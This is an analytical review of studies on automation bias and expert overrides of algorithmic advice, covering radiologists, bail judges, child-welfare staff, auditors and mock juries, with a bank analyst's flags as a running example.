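*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that US Army cadets resisted wrong advice better than members of the public. It compared 236 cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from features such as wing and tail shape whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft against a guide, the public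 switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates after statistical adjustment were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. Cadets were better at the task, so they probably started with more right answers, which suggests that the true gap in resistance is wider than these figures show.

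The cause of the gap is harder to establish. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and familiarity with AI, and the gap remained. But neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the comparison does not show that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

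As in the X-ray experiment, the source of the advice mattered little, and neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested as when they described it as still being tested, but the description made no significant difference to the public. An employer would want a reviewer to give more weight to a better-tested source, whether or not that source is a machine.

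Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This probably overstates the aversion to AI advice, because the count seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If 702 people each faced five easy rounds and 45% of those rounds had AI advice, there would be about 1,580 such rounds, close to the reported total of 1,592 for the public.

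### Does the bias shrink in real work?

Many experiments on automation bias use participants who have no reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews tests of AI systems, many of which explain their recommendations. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it hired workers from Amazon's online task market for jobs such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts a task unrelated to their work. In three studies, experts did something close to their own jobs, and the bias was much weaker. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on realistic tasks.

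Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias arose because participants had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. This is plausible, but their count of the studies is rough. Their three groups add up to ten studies instead of nine, and they tallied the studies' conclusions without combining effect sizes, so a study too small to detect a bias counts as much as a large one that found one.

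Mammography fits this explanation poorly, because radiologists doing a familiar task have often followed wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

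The study's design encouraged readers to defer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. After seeing ten correct suggestions out of ten, a reader could reasonably estimate the AI's accuracy at (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%, using Laplace's rule for predicting from a short record. That is higher than the readers' own accuracy, even when the AI's suggestion was correct. Deferring was sensible given what they knew, but it failed because the researchers had made the later suggestions less accurate.

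Another mammography experiment that Sánchez describes comes closest to an automated approval, because it measured what happens when an AI fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, so the difficulty of the cases alone cannot explain the misses. Sánchez treats the result as a signal, not an established effect, because the experiment had ten readers and a test set deliberately rich in AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* offers some support. It describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its unaided level.

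### What the set-up does to the estimates

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | Comparison without AI | Same advice from a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | No | No |
| Gaube, Suresh and colleagues | 2 of 8 cases | No | Yes |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Large errors in about half of images | Yes, two weeks earlier | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | Labels always uninformative | No | No |
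| Kahn and colleagues | About half of recommendations | Yes, each first answer | Yes |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 cases | No | No |

Researchers plant many errors because a study with one error in 500 cases would need thousands of readings to measure their effect. Planting so many inflates the total harm. In the Dratsch experiment, very experienced readers were 37 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. That difference produces about 11 additional incorrect readings per hundred if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but only about 0.4 if 1% are wrong.

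Each wrong suggestion may do more harm in practice, however. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A radiologist who meets a wrong suggestion every third or fourth case has much more reason to stay alert than the bank's analyst, whose model is wrong about one cleared account in 500.

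Written cases also distort the estimates in both directions. A physician working from a page can't examine the patient again, order a test or wait a day to see what develops, which are some of the ways doctors discover that a diagnosis is wrong. But whoever wrote the case has already picked out the relevant findings, which makes an error easier to spot, and participants know their decisions are being studied.

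Participants may have been careless because the cases were simulated and no patient could be harmed. But they also didn't risk a reprimand for departing from the advice, and that risk might make physicians more deferential at work. Bengio and colleagues note that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. A bank therefore can't assume that any of these percentages is the rate at which its own analysts will follow its model when it is wrong, and would have to measure that rate on its own cases.

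### What expertise, training and workload change

Expertise reduces deference to wrong advice but does not eliminate it. In the Dratsch experiment, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 60 points for inexperienced readers, 57 for moderately experienced readers and 37 for very experienced readers. The pathologists' reliance on the AI averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were grouped into four bands of experience, from under five years to over fifteen, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each higher band. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists read the images better than other physicians, but the quality of the advice changed both groups' accuracy by about the same amount.

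Experts who rely less on a model can also ignore its good advice, and years of practice don't guarantee that they can tell good advice from bad. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The specialists may have had little to learn from the suggestions, or they may have discounted them.

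There is less evidence about training. All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which did not fully protect them from following wrong advice. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. West Point cadets, who are taught about AI, followed wrong advice less often than the public, but they differed from the public in too many other ways to credit the teaching. Skitka warned a randomly chosen group of students about automation errors. The warning reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. None of these later experiments randomly assigned professionals to training and then measured both kinds of error.

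Workload is the easiest of the three for an employer to change. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgements in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. With the countdown, the weight pathologists gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the average error in the overturned cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. The researchers attribute the larger errors to heavier reliance on the AI. But if an expert and the AI are 20 points apart, the extra weight moves the expert's answer by only 1.4 points, so it can't explain most of the rise. With 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the rise could easily be chance.

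A countdown on one image is also a poor imitation of the time pressure pathologists face at work, which, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, usually comes from the number of specimens waiting. Parasuraman and Manzey's review linked inattention to manual tasks that compete with the automated one, and this experiment had no competing task. It also put every image on the pathologist's screen, whereas an analyst with 200 cleared accounts to finish by Friday can save time by never opening the list of transfers.

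## When experts overrule a model, are they right?

Experts are often wrong when they overrule a model, which is the best argument against protecting every override. If most overrides make decisions worse, an employer who encourages them will get more mistakes. The most detailed evidence comes from bail hearings, where a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and is free to ignore it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

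### Comparing judges with the algorithm

A judge may override the algorithm because she predicts differently, or only because she is more willing to release people. To isolate prediction, Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The result for judge *j* is

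$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$$

where *R<sub>j</sub>* is her release rate, *M<sub>j</sub>* is the misconduct rate among the people she released, and *M*<sub>alg</sub>(*R<sub>j</sub>*) is the rate among the people the algorithm would have released. A positive result means that she did worse than the algorithm.

Selective labels make it impossible to observe *M*<sub>alg</sub> directly, because some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail. But the court's rota matched judges with defendants almost at random, so judges on similar shifts saw similar people. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see 10% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 12%. A straight line through those points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below that score were released. The researchers repeated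 this for many scores to cover all the judges' release rates.

The method depends on extending those lines correctly, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines did not have to be extended far. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. On average, defendants' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm.

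The study also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this is much less certain. The estimate is based on a misconduct rate of 15.9% among the people judges released, against an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. The 14.7% has a standard error of 1.0 point, almost as large as the 1.2-point gap between the two rates. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

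By contrast, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that a court which followed a risk tool automatically would have misclassified more defendants than the judge did (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. However, in the cases that the judge decided without seeing the tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail about 36% of the time, and the judge imposed it only 25% of the time. A harsher rule wrongly restricts more harmless people even if it ranks defendants equally well, so the tool's threshold may explain its errors better than its ability to rank defendants by risk does. Angelova and her co-authors held release rates equal, so their study is better evidence on whether judges or tools predict more accurately. The Wisconsin trial is better evidence on what would happen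 if a court adopted a tool's recommendations unchanged.

### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than the other judges and had no more experience. To find out why they did better, the researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The better judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, so they probably benefited from information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges did worse than the model's predictions of theirs, which suggests that the same kind of information misled them.

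The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much misconduct. They also overreacted to memorable events. After police arrested someone for a serious violent crime while he was on release, these judges' release rates in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rates barely changed. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

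These labels are loose, because the researchers put a judge in the better group unless the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%. But luck can't explain all of the variation, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, treats the findings about better judges as suggestive because the sample was small. Albright suggests in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation can change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, so overrides may also reflect more than her predictions.

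### Adjustments without extra information

People who have no information beyond the model's have little to add to its predictions. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict American pupils' percentile ranks in a mathematics test. Participants received a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, which some had to accept and others could change. The average error was 17.4 percentiles for those who had to accept it and 18.0 for those who could change it.

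Participants were also less likely to adjust the recommendations that most needed it. They adjusted 60% of those that were wrong by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. They also made smaller adjustments to the badly wrong ones.

This is a warning against relying on human review to catch a model's serious errors, but the reviewers in the experiment had very little information. They saw only the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, so they couldn't tell when a pupil with an unpromising profile had done brilliantly. They also never learned how accurate their predictions were. The bank's analyst can at least open the importer's list of transfers.

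### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, do have other information when they decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool helps them by scoring each call from 1 to 20. It labels the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, and staff need a supervisor's approval to override that label. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a technical fault fed it some wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

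De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff had investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Staff also caught scores that were too low, which is closer to overruling an automated approval. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

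Staff treated calls with the same displayed score differently depending on whether the score was right, so they must have been using something besides the score. They had heard the caller's account, and they could look up the family's records in the county database, where the correct history was still available. This is private information, which the expert has and the model does not. It seems to have been useful, because among the calls in the 11 to 15 band that staff sent for a visit, social workers opened cases for more than half of the underscored ones, compared with 15% of the others.

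However, the fault gave staff an unusual advantage, since they could read the records that the tool had misread. The study is good evidence that experts can catch a broken model's errors, but weaker evidence that they can outperform a working one. These staff had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and later recruits may be less able to assess them without it.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool that was working properly. For a random selection of reported families, teams of social workers could see a risk score based on the family's history. The researchers measured harm from hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigates their families. Access to the score reduced children's admissions for injuries by 21%, even though teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimated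 that following the scores automatically would have done no better, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm.

Teams generally chose well when they overrode the tool. Among children with the highest score whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score and only about 0.1 above when they could, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The tool's designers had deliberately left out the current allegation, so the teams always had important information that the tool lacked.

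### Do the older results hold for stronger models?

Recent evidence suggests that overrides become less reliable as models improve. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People did about 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. In 2024, the same researchers had found a shortfall of 0.23, mostly with older kinds of AI. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because the higher scorer in each experiment is more likely to have been lucky.

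Whether the human or the AI is better at the task matters for overrides, and the average hides this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that, in the 2024 analysis, combining the two helped by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better and hurt by 0.54 when the AI was. Physicians are increasingly the weaker partner. Those who used AI did not reliably beat the AI working alone in any of the three randomised trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026).

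*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 cases only the model was right at first, and in 48 only the physician was. Physicians did not adopt the model's answer in 61 of the 171 and kept their own in 31 of the 48. So when they did not accept the model's answer in these cases, they were right 31 times out of 92, or 34%.

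That is a poor record for final decisions, but the physicians still showed some judgement. If they had chosen at random when to hold out, they would have been right about 22% of the time (48 out of 219). They did better when they thought that none of the cited sources supported the model, but even then they were right only about 41% of the time (23 out of 56).

A better model would lower these figures without any loss of skill, just as it would lower the analyst's confirmation rate. Let *a* be the number of cases where only the physician is right and *b* the number where only the model is. If she holds out in a share *k* of the former and *m* of the latter, the share of her hold-outs that are right is

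$$\frac{ak}{ak + bm}$$

With *a* = 48, *b* = 171, *k* = 0.65 and *m* = 0.36, this gives the 34%. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors, both on cases the physician gets wrong and on cases she gets right. Then *a* falls to 24, *b* rises to about 193, and only about 18% of her hold-outs are right. Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model. GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly.

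Experts still catch errors by recent models. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a physician who rejected an AI's advice to start thyroid medication before a confirmatory test. This is one example from a study of nine physicians, so it does not show how often such rejections are right. The child-welfare results may still hold with better models where experts have information that the model never receives, but that advantage shrinks as employers give models access to more records.

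### Deciding and being heard

A bail judge has the right to overrule a model, while the bank's analyst has at most the right to have her doubts recorded and examined. Poor overrides are a strong reason not to let experts decide alone, but a much weaker reason not to hear their doubts.

The difference lies in what a mistake costs. Earlier, a needless inquiry cost the bank 1 and approving a bad account cost it 99. Suppose that closing a sound account costs 50, and that the analyst flags 100 accounts like the furniture importer's, of which 25 are bad:

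| | Cost of mistakes on 75 sound accounts | Loss avoided on 25 bad accounts | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close every account** | 3,750 | 2,475 | −1,275 |
| **Investigate every account** | 75 | 2,475 | +2,400 |

Her doubts are equally accurate in both rows. At these costs, the bank should investigate an account if the probability of a problem is above 1%, but close it without an inquiry only if the probability is above about 34%. The physicians who persisted in disagreeing with the model were right about a third of the time, which would be an excellent confirmation rate for flags.

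An override also takes more knowledge when there are several possible answers, because knowing that the model is wrong doesn't tell the expert which answer is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which a model was unsure. When they rejected its wrong suggestions, they gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. A flag would still have recorded that they were right to doubt the model.

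In the bail study, a pretrial officer prepared a report before each hearing and could note aggravating factors that the algorithm ignored, such as a threat to a victim. Officers did so in about 10% of cases. These notes helped to predict misconduct, but the weaker judges gave them too little weight. Even if those judges had lost the power to override the algorithm, that would not have been a reason to stop the officers from writing the notes.

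Allegheny County's rule for mandatory investigations falls between the two rights, because staff can object to the label but need a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff still screened out 43% of the calls that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. The study can't show whether supervisors improved these decisions, because it had no comparison group whose staff could override the label without approval.

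The bail results weaken the case for hearing every doubt at length, since some experts' doubts may be no better than chance. An expert who flags a case also asks for it to be held, which temporarily overrides the model. A bank can usually delay a transfer for a day, but a surgeon in the middle of an operation may have to decide whether to follow the model before anyone can examine her doubt.

An institution also can't easily let only its best experts overrule a model. Even with almost 38,000 cases, Angelova and her colleagues found their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify reliably which judges were better than the algorithm.

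## How do managers, employers and juries judge people who flag or overrule?

The bank analyst's supervisor has far fewer cases to go on than the researchers who studied bail judges, perhaps ten or twenty of her flags a year. He usually rates them after learning what the inquiries found. This can lead to the outcome effect, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when she made it. Researchers have tested the effect most directly in auditing, where professional standards require scepticism but sceptical work often finds nothing wrong.

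### Sceptical auditors who find nothing

In an experiment published in 2016, Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart asked 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, to rate a junior's performance. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2019) with 89 seniors from two large accounting firms, all of whom had evaluated real staff.

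The seniors imagined leading the audit of a manufacturer. A junior called Sam noticed that revenue in the sporting goods division had risen by about 7%, even though its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about 20%. Sam asked questions, collected more evidence and went well over the time budget. The division turned out to have moved some of its work overseas. Some seniors then read that the revenue figures were correct, while the others read that the overseas operation was booking revenue too early, which is a significant misstatement.

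In both versions, Sam had the same grounds for suspicion and decided to investigate. The seniors rated Sam's overall performance from −5 to +5, where 0 meant that Sam had met expectations. Ratings averaged 3.26 when Sam found a misstatement and 1.65 when Sam found none. The 2016 figures were 3.18 and 1.69, so the result is unusually stable for a psychological experiment. Individual seniors' ratings varied a good deal. If you picked one senior at random from each group, the one from the misstatement group would give the higher rating about three times in four.

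Some of this gap is defensible. The seniors were rating overall performance, and catching a misstatement before publication benefits the firm. A finding is also some evidence that Sam investigated well. But Sam couldn't control whether the division had an innocent explanation, and the decision to investigate was equally good either way. The 2016 paper suggested that superiors rate juniors as though the juniors should have known from the start whether a misstatement existed. The 2019 data fit a related account. Seniors who read that Sam found nothing saw less benefit in the investigation, were more inclined to call the hours "lost time" rather than a normal cost of the audit, and gave lower ratings.

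Involving the supervisor earlier does not seem to help. The 2016 experiment varied how closely Sam consulted the senior and how strongly the company's audit committee supported the auditors, and neither removed the effect. Schaefer and Brazel add in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that the effect persisted even when the evaluators had approved the extra work themselves. At the bank, a supervisor might agree in March that the furniture importer deserves an inquiry, then mark the analyst down in December because the importer turned out to be innocent.

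The 2019 experiment tested another remedy. About half of the seniors saw a note in the budget file that described the odd figures, cited the auditing standards that called for extra testing and listed what Sam had done. The others saw the overrun without that note. The average ratings were:

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| **Misstatement found** | 3.17 | 3.35 |
| **No misstatement found** | 1.63 | 1.67 |
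| **Gap** | 1.54 | 1.68 |

The note had no detectable effect on the ratings, but each average comes from only 19 to 24 seniors. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap runs from a fall of about 1.3 points to a rise of about 1.6, so the note could have closed most of the gap without the experiment detecting it. About a fifth of the seniors also misremembered whether they had seen a detailed explanation, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Brazel and colleagues report finding the effect in three separate studies without managing to reduce it, which is better evidence that it is persistent.

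They suggest that a note might work better if it covered several fruitless investigations, because the evaluator would then see how common these are. They also suggest that evaluators may lack motivation more than information, in which case holding them accountable for their ratings might help. This is loosely consistent with a survey that Schaefer and Brazel summarise, in which auditors said that regulators' inspections and reviews of their working papers made them more sceptical, while time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so.

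These experiments tested supervisors near the bottom of the hierarchy, who averaged about three or four years in auditing. The 2019 group had more experience than the 2016 group and showed the same effect, but neither group included partners, and no real person's pay or promotion depended on the ratings.

### A penalty or a missing reward?

Brazel and his co-authors describe the lower rating as a penalty. Yet 1.65 is above zero, so on average the seniors thought that Sam had exceeded expectations even without finding anything. Whether Sam would have done better by keeping quiet depends on a comparison that neither experiment made. Let *R<sub>F</sub>* be the rating of someone who investigates and finds a problem, *R<sub>U</sub>* the rating of someone who investigates and finds none, and *R<sub>S</sub>* the rating of someone who sees the same warning sign and does nothing. Then

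$$\text{outcome effect} = R_F - R_U, \qquad \text{penalty for acting} = R_S - R_U$$

The first is about 1.6 points. The second could be positive, zero or negative, and it determines whether a junior who cares only about ratings should investigate when a finding is very unlikely.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments with practising auditors to separate three things that the earlier design had combined: whether the auditor acted on a suspicion, what the action found and whether it went over budget. They too found that auditors who identified a misstatement received higher ratings. But supervisors did not penalise auditors who identified none, even when the work went over budget. The researchers conclude that acting on scepticism improves auditors' evaluations. In 2023 Stefaniak, one of the four, listed a version of the work, titled *Reexamining the Outcome Effect*, as under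 review at a journal.

Marshall and her colleagues asked the better question for anyone deciding whether to speak up, and their answer is more encouraging, but the problem remains for two reasons. First, a supervisor can mark an analyst down for ignoring a warning sign only if he knows that she saw it, and if she keeps her doubts to herself, there is no record of them. Second, employers use ratings to rank people. If the bank promotes only its two highest-rated analysts, someone can miss a promotion by failing to earn a reward, just as she could by being penalised.

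Where problems are rare, that ranking is mostly luck. Suppose a team has ten analysts, all as skilled as the one in the worked example, so that 5.7% of their flags are right. Each raises ten flags a year, and investigators examine every flag and miss nothing. Each analyst then has about a 56% chance of finishing the year without a finding, so in a typical year five or six of the ten will have none. A supervisor who rated them as the seniors rated Sam would divide ten equally good analysts into two groups, and the members of each group would change the next year.

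The reward for findings also gives her little reason to flag. If the bank used the seniors' ratings, a flag with a 5.7% chance of leading to a finding would receive an average rating of 1.65 + 0.057 × 1.61, or about 1.74. That is less than a tenth of a point more than an unconfirmed flag would receive. For an auditor whose suspicions prove right half the time, the possibility of a finding would add about 0.8 points.

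Auditors seem to expect little credit for an inquiry that finds nothing. In experiments described by North Carolina State University (2021), they regarded a reward for such an inquiry as better than expected, and these rewards could even make them less sceptical afterwards.

### Bonuses for following the model

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam tested how managers reward people who, unlike Sam, get advice from an AI. In their laboratory experiment, decision-makers received an AI's recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then decided how large a bonus to pay them. The researchers varied how many of the AI's recommendations the managers could see.

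According to a press release on ResponseSource, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who departed from the recommendation, even when doing so was justified and led to a better outcome. Gaskell, in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, reports that managers were especially likely to penalise an override that ended badly. The two accounts suggest that managers judged people by their results and also penalised them for disagreeing with the recommendation.

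Part of that penalty could reflect a reasonable inference. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians who held out against a language model were right only about a third of the time. A manager who knows that someone overruled a model, but can't see why, might sensibly guess that she made a mistake. That guess can't justify the penalty when the manager knows she had good reasons. The researchers recommend that employers give managers better ways to evaluate the reasons for a departure, especially when those reasons rest on knowledge that is hard to write down.

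The press release overstates what a laboratory experiment can establish when it says the results clearly show that many organisations rely too much on AI. The managers in the experiment were setting bonuses for an artificial task, without the history that a real manager has with an employee. The press release also gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which matters because a 2% smaller bonus would affect an employee much less than a 40% smaller one.

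The experiment does make it harder to dismiss the cost of deviation as imaginary. This cost is the extra personal penalty for being wrong after going against the model. If *P* is the penalty for a mistake,

$$\text{cost of deviation} = P(\text{wrong after going against}) - P(\text{wrong after going along})$$

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built a formal model on a similar idea, in which a recommendation becomes a default and departing from it carries a penalty. Mock-jury experiments give a rough estimate of that penalty in one setting.

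### Juries and the missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what jurors learned about AI. The results for the brain bleed, which come mainly from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, were:

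| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| An AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| An AI also missed the bleed, and jurors saw how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| An AI caught the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same error in every version and the patient suffered the same harm, so the outcome effect can't explain the differences. In the second and fourth rows, the share was about 23 percentage points higher when the radiologist ignored a correct AI warning than when the AI made the same mistake. Most of that gap was extra blame for ignoring the warning, which raised the share by 17 points compared with using no AI. Sharing a mistake with the AI lowered the share by only 6 points, and with fewer than 300 people in each condition, a difference that small could easily be chance.

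Jurors had some reason to be harsher on the radiologist who ignored a warning. A warning is evidence, and she had it when she decided the scan was normal. But an AI's warnings, like the analyst's flags, can be mostly false when the problem is rare, so a radiologist who always deferred to them might treat many people for bleeding they didn't have.

Nobody sues over a warning that the radiologist rightly dismissed, so jurors see only a case in which the AI was right and the radiologist wrong, and they may take it as typical. Bernstein suggests that people often think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Telling jurors the AI's error rates corrects that impression, and in the experiment it reduced the blame they placed on the radiologist.

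A second experiment in 2026, described in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used the brain bleed case again with 282 participants, but varied the radiologist's workflow. The AI always flagged the scan as abnormal, and the radiologist always concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone who is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

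About 75% of participants (106 of 142) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53% (74 of 140) after reading it twice. The difference is 22 points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read the scan once, but the increase calculated from these figures is about 41%.

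Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who read the scan twice, even though that radiologist missed the bleed both times, so skill alone doesn't explain the leniency. They may have been rewarding extra care or respecting a judgement formed without the AI. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no version in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result. If jurors were rewarding extra care, any visible second look could give a hospital the same protection.

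Both experiments used members of the public who read a short case description. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them. But the lawyers who negotiate have to guess what a jury would do, so even a small shift in jurors' attitudes could affect settlements. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, thinks radiologists already respond to the risk. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. He expects the result to be needless scans, tests and anxiety for patients. The experiments measured jurors' reactions, so they don't show whether radiologists behave this way.

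### Ignoring a warning and doubting an approval

In the cases that drew the most blame, an AI had raised a warning and the radiologist dismissed it. The bank's analyst does the opposite when she doubts an account that the model has cleared. If she is wrong, the result is a needless inquiry and not an undetected problem:

| | Expert goes along with the AI and is wrong | Expert goes against the AI and is wrong |
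|---|---|---|
| **AI raises a warning** | Needless treatment or inquiry | Missed problem (73% of jurors blamed the radiologist) |
| **AI gives an approval** | Missed problem (50% of jurors blamed the radiologist) | Needless treatment or inquiry |

The jurors judged only missed problems, so the experiments don't cover the bottom right cell, where the analyst flags a sound account. A false alarm may also lead a customer to complain about a frozen account, or a healthy patient to sue over an unnecessary operation.

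Fear of a jury may therefore encourage people who review approvals to flag more of them. Half of the jurors blamed the radiologist even though the AI had also missed the bleed, so agreement with the model was a poor defence. An analyst who worried only about lawsuits over missed problems would flag every account she doubted even slightly. Pressure to stay quiet is more likely to come from her employer, who pays for the inquiries and can see how few of them succeed.

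It is also unclear whether reading a scan twice, first without the AI and then with it, reduces a radiologist's liability when the AI misses an abnormality (AJMC, 2026). The two readings might even count against her. If she suspected a bleed at first and changed her mind after the AI cleared the scan, the hospital's records would show that her first reading had been right.

### Rules that make agreement compulsory

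Some employers reportedly set rules in advance that make it hard for staff to overrule an automated alert. In 2023, Lisa Bannon described in the *Wall Street Journal* a cancer nurse in California who received an alert that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse believed the patient's leukaemia had triggered a false alarm, but hospital protocol required her to draw blood. She said she could override the alert only with a doctor's approval and faced discipline if she turned out to be wrong.

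Bannon also cited a survey of about a thousand nurses by National Nurses United, a trade union. Roughly a quarter said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were not in a patient's interests. Of those, about a third said they were not allowed to override it, and another third said they needed permission. The union has campaigned against the way hospitals use such tools, and the survey recorded nurses' opinions without checking whether the nurses or the algorithms were right.

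A hospital could still reasonably require a blood test after every sepsis alert, even if most alerts are false, because sepsis can kill within hours and the test costs little. Threatening nurses with discipline for a mistaken override is harder to justify, because the hospital already has a doctor to check the nurse's reasons and the threat discourages her from asking the doctor.

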